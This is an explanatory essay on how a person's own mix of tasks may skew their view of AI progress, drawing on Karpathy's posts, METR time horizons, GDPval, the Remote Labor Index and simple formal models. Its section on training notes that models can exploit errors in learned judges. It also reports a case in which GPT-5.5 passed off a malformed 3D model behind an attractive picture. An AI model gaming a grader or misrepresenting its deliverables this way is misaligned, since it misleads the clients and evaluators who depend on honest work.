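# How a person's own task mix skews their judgement of AI progress

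## The claim that people judge AI by their own tasks

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much better at some kinds of work than others, and are improving faster at some than others. People who use them for different work therefore see different evidence about AI progress. People disagree widely about how fast AI is advancing, and one explanation is that they generalize from their own work. On this account, a programmer sees rapid change and assumes it extends further than it does, while someone who mostly wants help with emails sees little change and assumes AI is changing little overall.

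Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who also led AI work at Tesla, gave a version of this explanation in a post on X on 10 April 2026. He was replying to an account called staysaasy, which had said that a person's awe at AI is "perfectly correlated with how much you use AI to code". Karpathy agreed that a gap in understanding was growing and offered two separate reasons for it.

One reason is that people have used different models at different times. Many people, he thought, tried the free tier of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their view too much. They laugh at its invented facts and share videos of ChatGPT's voice mode struggling with whether to drive or walk to the car wash, when the car has to be there to be washed. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, added on the same day that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker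 model than most people would guess. Users who ask for its knowledge cutoff get the answer April 2024.

Karpathy's other reason applies even to someone who pays $200 a month for the best model available. He wrote that the most dramatic recent gains have come in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research, partly because a computer can check the results and partly because AI companies earn more from it. Search, writing and advice have improved less, so a subscriber who asks only for advice could miss most of the change.

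These are different explanations, but Karpathy combines them in his post when he describes people. His impressed group pays for the newest models *and* uses them professionally for technical work. His unimpressed group uses old models and asks everyday questions. Because the groups differ in both model and task, comparing them can't show which one explains their opinions. A cleaner comparison would give two people the same current model but different work. Karpathy was confident about what that would show, but he offered no measurements.

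Even the car-wash question can support either explanation. Willison's point was about the model's age. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach's write-up of a Karpathy talk, instead uses a car wash 50 metres away to show how a model that is superb at code and mathematics can be stupid about something simple. The video alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right; someone would have to ask the best current model the same question.

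### Karpathy's later estimate, and his own change of mind

In October 2026 Karpathy returned to the subject and described the groups as a funnel, with a rough number for each. InternetUA's *Лише п'ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists his estimates. About six billion people have had almost no contact with language models, and another one to two billion occasionally use free chatbots. Some 20 million use the best commercial models professionally for technical work, and about 5,000 have access to stronger, unreleased systems inside the AI companies.

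Karpathy's figures are guesses, though their broad shape looks plausible. *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, compared them with a Microsoft estimate that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly a billion people, the bottom of Karpathy's range for casual users. Geier (2026) redrew the funnel in December with updated numbers and areas proportional to population, and put professional users in coding, mathematics and strategy at under 0.5% of humanity. If Karpathy's figures are roughly right, the 20 million are only one or two percent of all AI users, so an ordinary survey of AI users would include very few of them.

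The October post added a reason missing from the April one. According to *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, an article from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, people whose questions each need only a paragraph in reply can't find out what a model can do. They would need a large, hard problem that they really want solved. So two people with the same profession and subscription may still see different things if one brings bigger problems.

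Karpathy himself sits at one extreme. He told the *No Priors* podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to swarms of AI agents, according to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026). If people do overgeneralise from their own work, his impression of "staggering" progress needs the same scrutiny as the impressions of people who laugh at the voice mode. (He did confine that word to technical fields.)

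Six months earlier, in October 2025, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that useful AI agents were about a decade away. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes his remark from the interview that "the models are not there". One of his examples, quoted by Willison (2025), came from his own programming. The models kept misreading nanochat, a small, tightly arranged code base he had been writing for building a chatbot, because they expected more conventional code. According to 凤凰网, by late December he was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and by March he had mostly stopped writing code by hand.

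The models improved over the same months that his tasks changed, so his new opinion may simply have been correct rather than a result of the change in tasks. The nanochat episode is more useful for showing that "coding" is too coarse a category. A programmer with an unusual code base and a programmer writing standard web pages could have used the same model in the same week and reached opposite conclusions about it.

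### The basic terms

A person's *task mix* is the share of each kind of task among those they use AI for or see others use it for. An accountant's might be 70% spreadsheets and 30% emails. A *capability profile* lists how well an AI system does each task. For example, a model might be strong at fixing bugs, fair at summarising contracts and poor at telling jokes. Karpathy's argument uses both ideas, because how capable AI seems to a person depends on how well it does the tasks in their mix.

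The *jagged frontier* is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that it does badly. For example, a model may be able to reorganise a large program but get the car wash question wrong. The programmer's blog post *artificial adventures* calls AI models "jaggedly superhuman" at reading code in detail, after one found a bug that automated testing had missed. The programmer had tried this only on fairly small code bases, and found that cheaper models mostly gave confident but unfounded answers.

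*Level* is how good AI is now, and *rate* is how fast it is improving. A translator might find that AI translates well but no better than it did a year ago, which is a high level and a low rate. People often argue about "AI progress" without saying which they mean, and they can be right about one and wrong about the other.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems, for instance 500 programming problems with tests that a correct solution must pass. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon finishes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. Karpathy was describing the machine's running time, not its time horizon, when he wrote that OpenAI's coding system Codex could work for an hour on its own.

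A *verifiable reward* is a training signal that a computer can check automatically. Code can be checked by running tests, but no such test exists for whether a short story is good. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, rather than answering once. Codex, for example, acts as an agent when it edits files, runs the program and tries again.

Some of the disagreement about progress arises because people use the word "agent" in different ways. Karpathy meant something close to an employee or intern that one could hire, which is a demanding standard. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" the day before he heard Karpathy call that premature, and noticed that they were using different definitions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej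 Karpathy*, thought the label was defensible for someone who looked mainly at coding, but still more confusing than helpful. So whether someone judged the year a success or a disappointment could depend on their definition of an agent or on the field they looked at.

### The claim in four steps

With these terms, the claim comes apart into steps that researchers can check separately.

1. AI ability is uneven across tasks, in level, in rate or in both. If every task improved together, it wouldn't matter which ones a person happened to use.
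2. People's task mixes differ. If everyone brought the same tasks, they might all misjudge AI, but they would misjudge it in the same direction.
3. People generalise from their own tasks. A programmer who thinks "AI has become very good at programming", and stops there, has made no mistake.
4. People do not correct for it, or do not correct enough. Somebody who knows their work is unusual can allow for that, by reading about other fields or by trusting their own impression less.

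The first two steps only give people different evidence. A head teacher who says that AI has done little for running a school may be right about that. The error comes in the third step, when someone generalizes from their own work to AI as a whole. Karpathy's October post suggests that people don't always take this step. According to InternetUA, he describes executives and others whose work depends on dealing with people in person, who may well understand the general direction of AI without feeling any effect on their own jobs.

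The fourth step also needs a *reference mix* to correct towards, which is the set of task shares that fits the question. For a question about the whole economy, the mix would cover all paid work, while for one about software firms it would be mostly software. A programmer's own experience might be a good guide to software firms but a poor one to the whole economy.

The claim is easier to test because its predictions are fairly specific. People should be roughly right about AI's abilities in the work they know but wrong about them elsewhere. Programmers should guess too high for other fields, and casual users should guess too low for programming. General enthusiasm, by contrast, would raise a person's estimates everywhere, including in their own field. The claim also predicts that a person's opinion of AI should change when their tasks change, even if the model stays the same.

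Karpathy relayed an anecdote that comes close to this last test. Someone had suggested to him that OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly among the public, attracted so much attention because it was the first time many non-technical people had encountered the latest agents. Until then they had known AI as the ChatGPT website. But these people got new tasks and a better system at the same time, so the anecdote has the same flaw as his two groups.

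### Rival explanations

At least five other things could make heavy technical users think more highly of AI than everybody else does.

The two sides may be using different models, so each accurately describes a different product. Or the unimpressed may be describing an older system, one that was current when they last tried AI. Karpathy's first reason covers both explanations, and neither depends on what tasks people do.

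Material interest may also shape people's judgement, leading them to rate AI highly because they stand to gain from its success, or to run it down because it threatens their living. Karpathy wrote his April post before he joined the AI company Anthropic in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026) and his October post afterwards. Fortune reported in November, in a headline alongside Messer (2026), in *Collective[i] cofounder*, that Anthropic's stock market flotation would make its average employee worth over $40 million.

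A person's temperament, politics or beliefs about technology may affect their view of AI, whatever they use it for. Axios' article on the three realities describes "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. More hands-on use would presumably not win them over. Close knowledge of AI agents also doesn't lead everyone to expect sudden upheaval. Narayanan leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate agents, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) still defends the view of AI as a "normal technology", barring some future discontinuity. That view concerns AI's effects on society, though, and a person could hold it while rating the models very highly.

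Finally, the causation could be reversed, with people who already believe in AI using it more and giving it harder work. Axios cites an Anthropic finding that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. That correlation could arise because practice taught them to do so, or because believers kept using AI while doubters gave up.

In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, the software engineer Charity Majors (2026) recalls a conference speaker who described solving difficult engineering problems and finishing year-long rewrites in weeks, all by prompting AI. Majors knew many of the speaker's colleagues, who called the same projects a horror show and said that some teams were still cleaning up months later. The story could count against the task-mix claim, because everyone was talking about the same work at the same company. It could equally support the claim, because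 the speaker had watched the code appear while the colleagues had spent months repairing it, so they had met AI through different tasks. A claim that fits both readings is too loose to test. To test it properly, a researcher would have to record what people use AI for before asking what they think of it.

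## How AI ability varies by kind of work, and who uses it for what

The first two steps of the claim are that AI is better at some kinds of work than others and that people do different mixes of tasks. Researchers have measured the unevenness in AI ability by comparing the length of tasks AI can finish in different fields, asking professionals to choose between documents made by AI and by humans, and giving AI agents whole freelance projects to complete.

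### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first measured time horizons only on software and research tasks. To see whether other fields looked similar, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks, mostly with published AI scores, and worked out how long a person would need for each task. Some of these times came from people who had done the tasks, and others were estimates. For one mathematics benchmark, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself.

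METR then fitted a curve relating task length to success rate. If *h* is a model's time horizon and *t* is how long a task takes a person, the odds of success are e^(β × log₂(*h*/*t*)), leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The slope β, which averaged about 0.6 on METR's own software tasks, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

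The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, so they were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

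METR warned that each of these results was noisy. The true spread may also be wider, because benchmarks usually have to be easy to score, which makes them easier to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are barely represented in the nine benchmarks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, still predicts that horizons across all economically valuable work will differ by several orders of magnitude.

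Computer use has since improved a great deal, so anyone who still cites it as something AI can't do is relying on how AI performed in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a score of 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of one of METR's computer-use benchmarks. People scored about 72% on the original version.

### Documents from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested AI on office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work from their own jobs into tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed them. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human's work with an AI model's without being told which was which. A typical comparison took over an hour. Some graders may have guessed, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally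 referred to itself by name.

The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*, it scored 81% for counter and rental clerks and 76% for shipping and inventory clerks, but only 17% for industrial engineers and for film and video editors, and 2% for audio and video technicians. Software developers' and sales managers' tasks were both among its stronger ones, so the results don't fit a simple division in which AI is strong at technical work and weak at everyday work.

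The gaps between individual occupations are less certain than they look, because each score is based on only five tasks. A single awkward task could move a score by 20 points.

Results also varied by file type. Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time on PowerPoint files and 45% on spreadsheets, but only 14% on plain text, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2025). The low plain-text score may reflect harder tasks rather than poor writing, because, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, plain-text tasks come from different occupations than slides and spreadsheets do.

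By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Many of the weak occupations must have improved for the average to rise that far. But if every occupation counts equally, as many as 13 of the 44 could still be below 50% with an average of 84.9%. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* covers models from September and October 2026, and lists Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro within ten points of each other at about 1,860. These Elo ratings rank models against one another, so they don't show how often a model would match a professional.

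GDPval also leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues and anything that depends on unwritten knowledge. Each task comes with full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A manager who spends the day finding out what needs doing would find AI less capable than these scores suggest.

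### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, game development, audio production and data analysis, and the median project took 11.5 hours of human work. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

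In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met that standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). That is too few for a meaningful success rate for each type of project, but the successes across all the agents tested came mostly from audio editing, image generation, report writing, collecting data from the web, and code for interactive charts. The failures were often in architecture, games and websites, where an agent has to look at its own work or try it out to find mistakes. Some failures were basic, such as one agent delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

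Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 in its update *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These were still the top three models on Scale Labs' RLI leaderboard in late July 2026. The best score had risen more than sixfold in under a year, but the best model still failed at about five in six projects.

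GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but only 6.3% of freelance projects. Both tests compare AI with a paid human's work, and the difference comes largely from the kinds of task. GDPval tasks involve documents and come with detailed instructions, while the freelance projects include 3D models, floor plans and video. Even the freelance projects are tidier than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

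Task length explains little of the difference. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects doesn't fall as the time a person would need rises, although METR's curve assumes it does. The models couldn't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled professional, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. So a time horizon measured on software may be a poor guide to what AI can do in a design studio, even for jobs of the same length.

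### Uneven rates of improvement

The scores above mostly concern level. To compare rates, it helps to look at one company's successive models on many tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing printed string quartets (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
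| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% |

A one-point gain doesn't mean the same thing on every test, and a score near 100% has little room to rise. Still, someone who mostly does work like the design tasks would have had less reason to notice the new model than someone digitising sheet music. The gains on the two coding tests also differ a lot, so even two programmers might disagree about how big an improvement Astra was.

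*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against such sharp differences. It examined whether AI improves in sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks or gradually across many tasks at once, using more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found little sign of sudden jumps and concluded that improvement was mainly broad and steady.

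If this is right, two people who use AI for different kinds of text may see fairly similar rates of progress, which would weaken the task-mix claim for a large share of users. However, Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly help with, which leaves out the 3D modelling, video and hands-on work where AI has been weakest. Even when AI improves across many tasks, it can also remain much better at some than at others.

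### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to put a number on unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with people on each task, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. They take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how much people differ:

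z = (x − μ) / σ

A *z* of 1 means the model is one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. Extreme values are capped, for instance at 3 and −3, to keep one superhuman skill from outweighing the rest. The list of *z* values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index.

The worked example uses two tasks. On a mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, for a *z* of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8%, for a *z* of −1.02. The average of the two *z* values is about 0.49, and the index is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro had *z* values of 2.29 and 0.47. Its average rose to 1.38, and its index fell to 0.91 because its puzzle-solving improved more than its mathematics.

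So a model can get better overall and more even at the same time. An index of zero would mean only that the model was equally far above or below people at every task. The index depends heavily on which tasks are chosen, and two are far too few to show whether Gemini is becoming more even in general. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration.

They also suggest comparing the measured profile with the one users perceive. A mismatch could mean that people don't know how to get good results from the model, or that the benchmarks leave out the tasks people bring to it. This comparison would come close to testing the task-mix claim, but they don't carry it out.

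### One general factor and many uneven models

Epoch AI has found that one general factor accounts for much of the variation in benchmark scores, so a model that does better than its rivals on one benchmark tends to do better on the others too. This may seem to contradict the idea of a jagged frontier, because if there is one underlying ability, it might not matter which tasks a person uses to judge AI.

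The answer is that the factor describes differences between models, while jaggedness describes differences between tasks for the same model. Here are some invented success rates:

| | Code | Essays | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Model C | 90% | 60% | 20% |

The models rank in the same order on every task, so one factor would explain nearly all the differences between them. But each model is more than four times as successful at code as at floor plans. An analysis that looks for such factors normally starts by subtracting each benchmark's average score, which removes that gap. Someone who uses the models only for floor plans could correctly pick Model C as the best of the three and still badly underestimate how well it writes code.

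Actual systems show a similar pattern. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiled six AI systems on capabilities such as memory, planning and understanding space. Performance varied more between capabilities than between model families. This suggests that switching to a different kind of task would change a person's impression of AI more than switching to another company's model.

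However, models don't always rank the same across kinds of work. In *JobBench*, a test of AI agents on work from various occupations, GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 overall and Opus 4.6 scored 36.7. But on bookkeeping GPT-5.4 scored 19 and Opus 4.6 scored 51, so a bookkeeper who tried only the overall leader would have missed a much better tool.

### Why some fields improve faster

Part of the explanation is probably how companies train the models. Suppose a company wants a model to become better at fixing bugs, using the verifiable reward that code tests provide:

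1. It gives the model a faulty program, along with a description of the fault.
2. The model writes many different repairs.
3. A computer runs tests on each repair, usually within seconds or minutes, and records which ones pass.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make the choices that led to passing repairs more likely, and the others less likely.
5. The company repeats this with many thousands of programs.

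A short story can't go through the third step, so the company has to either pay people to compare stories, which is slow, or train a second model to predict which story people would prefer. The second model is faster but makes mistakes, which the model being trained can learn to exploit.

AI work can be hard to judge, even in benchmarks. Two professionals grading the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators had accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture it had made with an image generator. A judge that never opened the 3D file would miss the deception, and training a model with that judge would reward it.

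Verifiable rewards don't fully explain why AI ability varies by kind of work, because companies can also train models on work that needs human judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that further training improved an experimental GPT-5's performance on GDPval. Morris and colleagues mention only as a possibility that training on verifiable rewards makes models more jagged.

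The supply of training data may also matter. The internet holds vast amounts of code, often with discussion of what was wrong with it and how it was fixed. Much less public material shows how an architect turns a client's sketch into a finished plan. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues had to buy examples from freelancers, at an average of $41 each, and fewer than half of the 550 projects they initially collected passed their checks. Gathering enough such work to train a model would cost far more.

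The third likely cause is money. Karpathy's April post argued that AI companies earn more from technical work. Better technical ability also helps the companies directly, in a way that better poetry would not. OpenAI used its coding agent to improve how it runs its own models, and says this made them produce text more than 20% faster.

These causes are hard to separate because software scores highly on all of them: its results are easy to check, examples are plentiful and customers pay for it. Fields where only some of the causes apply are more informative. Transcribing printed music is easy to check and presumably has a small market, yet Astra improved at it enormously. That fits the checking explanation better than the revenue one, although an improvement in reading images could have produced the same gain.

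### What people use AI for

AI companies' own records give the best large-scale picture of what people use AI for, and usage differs a lot between services. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, sorted a large sample of messages by purpose. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages were requests for practical guidance, 24% were requests for information, 24% were about writing and only 4.2% were about programming.

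Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks use of its Claude models, showed a very different mix of tasks in the same month. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of the conversations sampled from its chat service, followed by educational tasks at about 12%. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the share for computer and mathematical tasks was 44%.

The two studies categorize use differently. OpenAI's classifies individual messages by what the user wanted, while Anthropic's matches conversations to a list of occupational tasks, which spreads writing and advice over many occupations. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 4% and 36%. According to Karpathy, AI had improved least in the kind of use that a typical ChatGPT message came from in 2025.

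The ChatGPT study left out business accounts and programmers who use OpenAI's models through other software, which probably makes coding look rarer than it is. Anthropic's figures cover one company whose models are popular with programmers, so they don't represent AI users in general. Neither study includes people who don't use AI but form an opinion from what they see others do with it. Both also describe 2025, before many of the agents discussed above existed.

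A bigger problem for the second step of the claim is that it concerns people, while these figures are shares of messages and conversations. A few thousand heavy users could account for much of the coding on a service. The same person might also use Claude to write code and ChatGPT to find recipes, and the two companies' records would then make one broad task mix look like two narrow ones. Following individuals across all the tools they use would settle this, but each company has data only on its own.

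People with different jobs may also need more similar things from AI than their job titles suggest. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which mental abilities their work required, and found that the fields shared a core set of abilities. An accountant and a social worker both have to remember what a client said and explain a decision clearly. If AI's strengths and weaknesses follow those abilities, the two might form similar impressions of it even though they share almost no tasks.

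## How the same progress looks fast to one user and slow to another

Two invented examples, one about task length and one about type of work, show how much a person's task mix can change the progress they see.

### Short, medium and long tasks

Suppose that a model with a time horizon of *h* hours completes a task that takes a person *t* hours with probability

*h* / (*h* + *t*)

If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, this gives 50%, as it should. Suppose the horizon grows eightfold each year, which means it doubles every four months. The table shows three users, each with tasks of a single length.

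| Task length | Horizon of 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 67% | 94% | 99% |
| 200 hours | 0.5% | 4% | 24% | 72% |

In the first year, as the horizon grows from 1 hour to 8, only the user with four-hour tasks sees a large improvement. The model could already do nearly all the three-minute tasks, so their success rate could barely rise. It had almost no chance of completing the 200-hour tasks, and its chance was still small after the eightfold improvement. Someone who tried 20 of them at the end of the year would have a 46% chance of seeing all 20 fail.

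Progress is easiest to see on tasks that the model completes about half the time. Doubling the horizon raises the success rate from 50% to 67% on such a task, but only from 95% to 97% on an easier one and from 0.5% to 1% on a much harder one. When the horizon grows from 1 hour to 8, success rises most on tasks of about 2.8 hours (the square root of 1 × 8), from 26% to 74%.

A steady trend can therefore look like a sudden jump that comes at different times for different people. The horizon grows at the same rate throughout, but in the third year the user with four-hour tasks gains only 5 points and might conclude that AI has stalled. The user with 200-hour projects sees success triple that year and might conclude that AI has just taken off.

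Percentage points may not match what people notice, though. In the first year, someone who gives the model 100 three-minute tasks a day would see daily failures fall from about five to fewer than one, and might well call that a big improvement. The odds of success (successes per failure) rise exactly eightfold for all three users.

The formula comes from a simple model of difficulty in Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. In the model, the task and the AI each get a batch of random numbers, with more numbers for a longer task or a better AI. The AI succeeds if the highest number is in its batch. If the AI has *h* numbers and the task has *t*, the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*).

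This is METR's curve from the previous section with a slope β of 0.69. When Hilton fitted METR's data, the slopes for AI models ranged from 0.49 to 0.78. With METR's average slope of 0.6, the success rate on four-hour tasks would rise from 23% to 65%, which is hardly different from the result with 0.69.

Another plausible curve makes the contrast between users sharper. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord considers an agent that is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, so its chance of success halves each time the task gets one horizon longer. Success on four-hour tasks would then rise from 6% to 71%, while success on 200-hour tasks would stay below one in 30 million. Hilton thinks both curves fit the data about equally well, and that the truth is probably a mix of the two.

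The 200-hour row is guesswork under either curve, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length, as the freelance projects showed, but the argument works with any measure of difficulty as long as success is nearly certain on the easiest tasks and nearly impossible on the hardest.

### Different kinds of work

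For the second example, suppose AI's success rate rises by 40 points in coding, 10 in writing and 5 in advice. Each person assumes that the average gain on their own tasks is the average gain overall.

| | Coding | Writing | Advice | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mix | 10% | 40% | 50% | 10.5 |
| Programmer | 80% | 10% | 10% | 33.5 |
| Novelist | 0% | 80% | 20% | 9 |

The programmer's average, for example, is 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 33.5, which is 23 points too high. The novelist's task mix is unusual too, but their average is only 1.5 points too low because writing happened to improve at close to the average rate.

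A general formula explains when an unusual mix leads to a large error. For each kind of task *i*, let *wᵢ* be its share of the reference mix, *pᵢ* its share of the person's mix and *gᵢ* the gain. The person's *relative exposure* is *rᵢ* = *pᵢ*/*wᵢ*. For the programmer, this is 8 for coding, because 80% is eight times 10%. The error is the person's average gain minus the reference average:

error = Σ *pᵢgᵢ* − Σ *wᵢgᵢ* = Σ *wᵢ*(*rᵢ* − 1)*gᵢ*

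Under the reference mix, the average of *rᵢ* is Σ *wᵢ* × *pᵢ*/*wᵢ* = Σ *pᵢ* = 1. The right-hand side is therefore the *covariance* of relative exposure and gain, a measure of how far the two tend to be high together:

error = Cov(*r*, *g*)

The covariance equals the correlation between exposure and gain, multiplied by the standard deviation of each. So a person makes a large error only if their mix is unusual, gains differ between tasks, and the tasks they do unusually often are the ones that improved unusually fast or slowly. In the example, the correlation is 0.97 for the programmer but only −0.18 for the novelist. (The ratio *r* doesn't exist for a task with no share in the reference mix, but one can still subtract the two averages directly.)

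Gains tend to differ more between kinds of work when training on one kind does little to help with others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* treats companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as evidence that such transfer is limited, though it says companies might buy the data even if transfer were excellent.

The same formula applies to the level of AI ability if *g* is the current success rate. A person can overestimate the level while underestimating the rate of progress, or the reverse. Suppose the reference mix has equal shares of the three task lengths in the first example. After the first year, average success is 57%, up 18 points. Someone who brings only three-minute tasks would put the level at 99% and the gain at 4 points.

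Using AI more doesn't remove the error if the mix of tasks stays the same. A programmer who has tried 10,000 tasks has a tenth of the random error of one who has tried 100, but both estimates centre on 33.5 instead of 10.5. Xiao-Li Meng derived a closely related formula for surveys in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, in which the error depends on the correlation between people's answers and whether the survey includes them. According to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, bigger skewed samples can mislead people more because the usual error bars count only random error. Heavy users may likewise grow more confident in estimates that are no more accurate.

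### Gans's bridge

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason why users in general might meet worse performance than benchmarks suggest. The model works as follows:

1. All possible tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
2. The AI knows the right answer at scattered places on the line, called *knowledge points*, and there are gaps between them.
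3. Within a gap, the right answer wanders at random. The AI guesses by drawing a straight line between the known answers on either side.
4. The guesses are worst in the middle of a gap. Averaged over the gap, the expected squared error is one-sixth of its length, so longer gaps mean worse answers.

Users can't see where the knowledge points are. Gans compares them to people crossing a bridge whose pylons are the knowledge points. The bridge alternates between stiff, safe spans of 2 metres and spans of 8 metres that sag. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres, they should refuse to cross, even though the engineer's figure is within that limit.

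The covariance formula gives the same result. If the reference mix counts each span once, the walker's relative exposure is 0.4 for a short span and 1.6 for a long one. The covariance of exposure and length is 1.8 metres, which is the difference between 6.8 and 5.

The average gap a user meets is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of gap length divided by its mean. For the bridge, CV is 0.6. If the knowledge points are scattered completely at random, CV is 1 and the average gap a user meets is twice the ordinary average. Managers who choose an AI system by its benchmark scores could then find their workers' results disappointing, even though the scores were accurate.

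Gans also argues that benchmarks can exaggerate how much users gain from better models. He measures reliability as the error a user can tolerate divided by the average error. With randomly scattered knowledge points, a rise from 2 to 4 on the benchmark would be a rise from 1 to 2 in use, which is half as large, but reliability doubles in both cases. Likewise, if the number of pylons doubles, the engineer's average falls from 5 metres to 2.5 and the walker's from 6.8 to 3.4. So Gans's model is better at explaining why users think less of AI's current ability than why they see slower improvement.

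Another part of the model does help to explain why people miss improvements. Suppose people give AI only the tasks they already trust it with, and learn from each result only about similar tasks. Then an improvement elsewhere won't change what they believe or do until they try something new. A novelist who gave up on AI for plotting two years ago could use the latest model every day to check spelling and still miss a large improvement in plotting. However, improvements close to what people already do can encourage them to try slightly harder tasks.

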